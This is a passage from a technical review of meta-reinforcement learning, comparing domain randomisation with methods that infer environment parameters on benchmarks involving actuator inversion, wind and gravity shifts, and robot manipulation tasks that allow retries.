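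$$\dot x = c_1 a + c_2 a^2.$$

When x is too high, the agent needs a negative rate, so the sign of $c_1$ determines the direction of the action and $c_2$ limits its size. With $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 4$, an action of −0.1 gives a rate of −0.06, which lowers x, while an action of −1 gives a rate of 3, which raises x further. Benad and colleagues call this environment weakly non-overlapping because its parameters vary continuously but a fixed policy does badly.

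Engineers do meet such cases. Reversed motor polarity, swapped cables, mirrored joints and inverted remote controls all change what a command does.

### How the benchmark works

The results cover 14 environments, five overlapping and nine non-overlapping, each with two parameters that vary. A point mass varies in its weight and its wiring, for example, and a ball-in-cup task varies in gravity and string length. For each environment, Benad and colleagues drew 20 parameter settings for training, 20 new ones from the same range to test interpolation, and 20 from outside it to test extrapolation. The point mass weighed 0.5 to 1.5 in training and 0.1 to 0.5 or 1.5 to 2.0 in the extrapolation test. Gravity in the ball-in-cup task ranged from 8 to 12 in training and reached as low as 1 and as high as 20 in the extrapolation test.

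In the extrapolation test, only the continuous parameters leave their training range. Both wirings occur in training, so the test includes no new kind of inversion and measures whether a policy can still recognise the wiring on an unfamiliar body.

The experiments used ten training seeds per method and ten episodes per setting, and each return was rescaled between fixed bounds for its environment. The scores below are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results so that a few extreme runs can't dominate. All eight methods trained on the same 20 settings. All except Amago use soft actor-critic with standard hyperparameters, and Amago also has many more parameters than the rest.

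| Method | What the policy receives | All | Overlapping | Non-overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | The state only | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Concatenation | True parameters, next to the state | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Decision Adapter | True parameters, through a hypernetwork | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Amago | A recurrent memory of the episode | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| DMA | z from an encoder that learns by predicting the dynamics | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
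| PEARL-style variant | The same, with a probabilistic z and a KL penalty | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| DMA\* | As DMA, with masking and normalisation in the encoder | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| DMA\*-SH | As DMA\*, with z acting through a shared hypernetwork | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The 0.74 comes from a variant of PEARL whose encoder learns by predicting next states, whereas the encoder in Rakelly and colleagues' published version learns from the critic's error. Benad and colleagues made the change because the 2019 PEARL experiments mostly varied rewards, while AIB varies only the dynamics. They also tried VariBAD, which handled a point mass with varying friction but struggled with reversed wiring and with the $c_1, c_2$ environment, so they left it out of the main comparison.

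### Where the fixed policy ties and where it fails

On overlapping environments, domain randomisation and concatenating the true parameters both scored 0.71. The PEARL-style variant scored 0.76, a real but small improvement of about 7 per cent. The confidence intervals for the two scores (0.67 to 0.73 and 0.74 to 0.77) don't overlap.

On non-overlapping environments, the fixed policy scored 0.41, while every method with some information about the environment scored between 0.72 and 0.80. Having that information therefore mattered far more than how the policy got or used it. The pattern is clearer in individual environments. The table gives their average returns on new settings within the training range, with the top of the scoring scale in brackets.

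| Environment | What varies | Domain randomisation | True parameters, concatenated | PEARL-style variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup (1,000) | Gravity, string length | 957 | 976 | 977 |
| Walker (1,000) | Gravity, motor strength | 909 | 904 | 912 |
| Point mass (100) | Mass, swapped axes | 54 | 77 | 75 |
| Point mass (100) | Mass, reversed wiring | 17 | 75 | 73 |
| Robot arm, small target (1,000) | Arm length, reversed wiring | 291 | 724 | 736 |
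| $c_1, c_2$ regulation (200) | Both coefficients | 63 | 181 | 173 |

A policy that always assumed normal wiring would succeed about half the time and score roughly 38, but the baseline scored only 17. Training on contradictory data apparently stopped it from learning even that policy. The fixed policy did better with swapped axes, as expected if diagonal pushes still work.

Part of the gap on overlapping environments has little to do with generalisation. For a point mass with varying friction, domain randomisation scored 72 (confidence interval 56 to 81), concatenation scored 71 (55 to 79) and Amago scored 82 (81 to 82). The wide intervals for domain randomisation and concatenation suggest that some of their training runs failed outright and that the successful runs were about as good as any other method's. Outright failure is plausible because the agent gets a reward only at the goal.

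Benad and colleagues attribute the PEARL-style variant's weakness on non-overlapping environments to its KL penalty, which favours a smooth z where the task needs two distinct ones. Their scores support only a mild version of this claim. The variant scores 0.73 against 0.80 for DMA\*-SH, but it is level with the policy that receives the true parameters by concatenation and far ahead of the fixed policy. In a task where a cart balances a pole, with reversed wiring and pole lengths outside the training range, the variant scored 842, while the two policies given the true length and wiring scored 731 and 808.

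The labels depend partly on whether strong baselines without the parameters had failed, so domain randomisation's poor average on "non-overlapping" environments is partly a result of the labelling. The size of the failure is still informative, and so is the absence of failure in other environments.

### Inside and outside the training range

Each method's overall score on new settings inside the training range was within 0.01 of its training score, so 20 training settings were enough to cover two parameters. Extrapolating beyond that range was harder for every method.

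| Method | Overlapping, inside | Overlapping, outside | Non-overlapping, inside | Non-overlapping, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Concatenation | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Decision Adapter | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Amago | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| DMA | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| PEARL-style variant | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
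| DMA\* | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| DMA\*-SH | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

On overlapping environments, all eight methods lost between 0.23 and 0.26 outside the range, including the two that knew the true parameters. Knowing or inferring the environment therefore did not reduce the loss. The uniform drop suggests that the tasks themselves became harder. Even an ideal controller may earn less when catching a ball on a string under twice the usual gravity.

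DMA\*-SH's headline improvement over domain randomisation is 58.1 per cent (0.68 against 0.43), measured in the extrapolation test across all 14 environments. The improvement is 7.3 per cent on the overlapping environments and 97.3 per cent on the others, so the headline figure depends on the benchmark's mix of the two.

The ranking among the informed methods is less certain than their lead over the fixed policy. DMA\*-SH has 4.1 per cent more parameters than the Decision Adapter, which is close to a fair match, and it trains 43.5 per cent faster. But its masking rate and normalisation were chosen using scores on six of the benchmark's own environments, averaged over all three sets of settings, including the extrapolation set. The PEARL-style variant's KL weight was chosen after similar tests. This tuning may explain part of a lead of 0.03 or 0.04 over the Decision Adapter, but not the gap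 of 0.3 between the fixed policy and the rest.

### How an inferred z can beat the true parameters

Inferring what another agent knows can't add information, so any advantage has to come from the form in which the policy receives the information.

One such difference is range. In the $c_1, c_2$ environment, both coefficients lay between −5 and 5 in training and had absolute values between 5 and 10 outside that range. The score of the policy with concatenated parameters fell from 181 inside the range to 126 outside, because its inputs took values that never occurred in training. The PEARL-style variant fell only from 173 to 165, and DMA\*-SH from 182 to 173. An encoder's input shows how x moves in response to actions, and a stronger response in the same direction calls for an action in the same direction. DMA\*-SH also normalises z into two groups of four non-negative numbers, with each group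 summing to 1, so z can't leave the region it occupied in training. The PEARL-style variant lacks that step and its score fell by a similar amount, so the normalisation is at most part of the explanation. The Decision Adapter also had the true coefficients and fell only from 183 to 172, which suggests that the concatenated policy's drop came more from concatenation than from using the true parameters.

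An encoder can also leave out information that the policy doesn't need. For the point mass with reversed wiring, Benad and colleagues compared the average z across masses and wirings. The cosine similarity between different masses was close to 1.0 under the same wiring, but only about 0.14 to 0.23 across wirings. The encoder had kept the wiring, which decides the action, and mostly dropped the mass, which barely affects it. A policy that receives the exact mass has to learn to ignore it. Across their tests, the z of DMA\*-SH contained less information about the true parameters than the z of simpler versions, and its policy got more reward. They also prove a bound on the noise in the policy's gradient that grows with the spread of z, so a z that varies less for irrelevant reasons should make learning steadier.

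Ndir and colleagues took this idea further by training the encoder on the actor and critic losses, so that what the policy needs determines what z contains. Their encoder takes 20 transitions and averages its outputs into two numbers, which they call behaviour-specific context. They compared it with an encoder trained by prediction, with a policy given the true parameter concatenated to the state, and with a policy trained on the same environments without any context. The table gives the total return accumulated during training, in thousands, averaged over ten runs.

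| Task and what varies | Nothing | True parameter | Encoder, by prediction | Encoder, by policy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, time between steps | 287 | 284 | 285 | 286 |
| Pendulum, length | −116 | −81 | −109 | −79 |
| Mountain car, motor power | 2 | 1,105 | 104 | 511 |
| Four-legged robot, torso mass | 58 | −21 | 54 | 62 |

The mountain car task involves actuator inversion, since its motor power ranged from −5 to 5 and a negative value reverses the effect of an action. The fixed policy learned almost nothing there, and the agent given the true parameter scored more than twice as high as the best agent using an inferred z. On the cart-pole task, all four agents tied.

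On the four-legged robot, the policy given an inferred context z did far better than the one given the true mass, but z held no usable information about the mass, which weakens this result as evidence for inference. Ndir and colleagues tested how well a standard regression method could recover the mass from z. The mean squared error was about 1,108 with their own encoder and 1,222 with the predictive one. Always guessing the average mass would have given about 990 over the test masses and far less over the training masses. The policy that received no context also did nearly as well as the one with z. One possible reason the true mass did harm is its scale. It lies between 25 and 75, while joint angles are a few units at most, so without rescaling it can swamp the network's first layer. Training also ran for only 30,000 steps, so the total rewards mostly reflect how quickly each agent started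 to learn.

Scores in the held-out tests are scaled so that a random agent gets 0 and an agent trained only on the default parameter value gets 1. The behaviour-specific encoder scored between 1.03 and 1.09 on the cart and pole and on the four-legged robot, both inside and outside the training range, so an agent trained only on that value would have done almost as well. On the pendulum it scored 1.01 inside the range, against 0.47 for the predictive encoder. On the mountain car the predictive encoder did better, scoring 0.58 against 0.32 inside the range and 0.55 against −0.12 outside it. The behaviour-specific encoder, which was trained through the policy's loss, seems to have done worst on the one task where the agent had to identify the environment.

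This is consistent with Benad and colleagues' finding that returns fell to near zero on the non-overlapping environments they tested when they let the actor's gradient reach their shared hypernetwork. Early in training, a wrong guess about the wiring makes the reward nearly uninformative, whereas predicting the next state gives clear feedback from the first transition. Without a shared hypernetwork, letting the actor's gradient through had only a modest effect.

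### Why a fixed policy often ties

A tie can mean that the method failed to infer the environment, or that there was nothing to gain by inferring it. Smirnov and colleagues proposed a way to tell these apart, which they call predictive headroom. It is the gain in next-state prediction from knowing a hidden parameter $\theta$, introduced earlier, which they write as an average KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(\theta,s,a)}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(P^\theta(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\Big\|\,\bar P(\cdot \mid s,a)\Big) = I(\theta;\, s' \mid s,a).$$

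Here $\bar P$ is the best prediction without $\theta$. It averages the predictions for all values of $\theta$, weighting each value by its probability given that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.

One of their three environments is the hidden force that pulls a point mass toward a corner, described earlier. The other two are small grid rooms. In the wind task, a hidden drift can push the agent one cell along each axis after a move, unless a wall is in the way. The probability of a push stays fixed for the episode. In the resistance task, each action fails with a hidden probability between 0 and 0.9. They collected 5,000 episodes of random actions per task and computed three figures. The first treats all positions and all winds as equally likely. The second uses the positions the agent actually visited but still treats all winds as equally likely at each one. The third is the headroom,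 which also accounts for some winds being more likely than others in a given place.

| Task | All positions, all winds equal | Visited positions, all winds equal | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Hidden corner | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

(For the other two tasks, "winds" means "hidden parameters".) The wind task is less demanding than its 0.871 nats of possible gain suggest. The first drop, to 0.620, happens because the wind drives the agent against a wall, where further pushes have no effect. The second drop is much larger because being against the left wall is evidence of a wind from the right, so once the agent has drifted there, a memoryless predictor can infer most of what it needs from the agent's position.

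Resistance has little headroom for a different reason. When an action would move the agent if it worked, knowing the failure probability improves the prediction by only about 0.15 nats, because the action could succeed under nearly every value of that probability. The average falls to the 0.062 in the table because, in an empty room, four of the grid's seven actions do nothing anyway and walls block some of the forward moves.

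Resets restore the headroom lost when the state reveals the context. Moving the agent to a random position and direction every ten steps, with the wind unchanged, raised headroom in the wind task from 0.078 to 0.411 (the baseline differs slightly because it comes from a separate data set). Resetting every two steps raised it to 0.723.

A fixed policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ has the same inputs as that memoryless predictor. If the state already reveals the wind, the policy can compensate for it without z, and inferring the wind adds almost nothing. If the parameter barely changes what happens next, inferring it helps little. Either would produce the ties on AIB's overlapping environments and CARL's mixed results, even if every encoder worked perfectly.

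Unlike a steady wind, actuator inversion leaves no trace in the state when the policy pushes at random. This can be worked out by hand for a point mass that starts at rest and a policy that pushes it left or right with equal probability. Reversing the wiring mirrors every possible path, and each mirrored path is just as likely as the original. Position and velocity therefore carry no evidence about the wiring, while without noise the next state reveals it completely, so the headroom stays at ln 2, or 0.693 nats, however long the episode lasts.

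Headroom is only a candidate explanation for those ties, because Smirnov and colleagues trained no policies. A trained policy visits different states from a random one, so its headroom has to be computed from its own data. Headroom also concerns prediction, and a parameter can matter for prediction but not for control, or the reverse. The mass of AIB's point mass affects every next state but hardly changes the right action, while a crosswind that matters during one second of a landing would barely change the average headroom. Episodes in the grid rooms end at the goal, so winds that blow the agent there quickly contribute fewer transitions, and part of the measured drop may come from that imbalance. Researchers could test the explanation by computing headroom for a benchmark's trained policies and comparing it with the gain from z, which would need only the simulator's transition probabilities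 and the parameter labels.

### A humanoid in wind and altered gravity

Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, tested the same question on a robot that is harder to control, a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints. The robot has to imitate human movements from LAFAN, a set of 4.6 hours of motion capture. Its controller is a behaviour foundation model, a policy that learns without task rewards to pursue many possible objectives. The policy receives a vector that specifies which objective to pursue but contains no information about the physics.

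A second vector describes the physics and serves as the task variable. At every step, a transformer computes this vector from the history so far. The transformer learns by predicting either the next state or a learned summary of it, and the version that predicts the summary also learns to infer which action led from one state to the next.

One fixed policy was trained under normal wind and gravity, and another across the whole range, with wind from any direction and gravity from 0.8 to 1.2 times normal. The table gives the average error in joint positions, where lower is better.

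| Policy | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, trained in one environment | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Fixed, trained across all of them | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| With z, encoder predicts the next state | 125.3 | 149.3 |
| With z, encoder predicts a summary | 121.5 | 145.9 |

Of the two fixed policies, the one trained with domain randomisation had 13 per cent more error than the specialist in distribution and 22 per cent less out of distribution. The better of the two encoders closed 72 per cent of the in-distribution gap between the randomised policy and the specialist, but outside the training range it improved on the randomised policy by less than 4 per cent. The four policies ranked in the same order on three other measures of tracking error. The results have no error bars, so the encoder's small out-of-distribution gain in particular could disappear in another run.

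Grigsby and colleagues also found that the randomised policy, when trying to get up from the ground, sometimes moves as if there were wind when there is none, and loses its balance. The baseline may have been a little stronger than a strictly memoryless policy, because the controllers' observations include a short history of sensor readings and actions. If so, the measured benefit of z is an underestimate.

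The gain was much larger in the diagnostic test, a grid whose cell labels follow a hidden permutation, so that crossing a border seems to move the agent to an unrelated place. A 5 by 5 grid has about $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ such permutations. The plain model's performance collapsed as soon as it was trained on several of them, and the version with an inferred z recovered. Environments that differ in wind or gravity overlap much more, so a fixed policy already achieves most of the possible performance.

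### Robots that may try again

The last comparison uses manipulation tasks in which a single attempt almost always fails. In *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested simulated robots on sliding a brick of unknown friction, pushing or picking up a bar with a hidden centre of mass, opening a box and turning a tap. They counted the attempts each method needed, over 400 trials per task.

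A policy that only imitated demonstrations needed 10.2 attempts for the brick, 11.3 to push the bar and 9.8 to pick it up. On the brick, a PEARL-style method with a probabilistic task variable needed 5.0. The imitating policy can't learn from a failed attempt, so it has no more information on its second attempt than on its first. For the box and the tap, where the hidden property isn't a continuous quantity, it needed only 2.6 and 4.5 attempts, so a method that learns from its failures has less to gain.

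The cleaner test compares two versions of the paper's own policy, identical in the part that chooses actions. The version that received an encoding of earlier attempts needed fewer attempts on all five tasks than the version that received nothing about them. The full method, SCOUT, did better still. It starts from a learned z and, after each attempt, adjusts z by gradient descent until its predictions match what the object did, keeping all network weights frozen.
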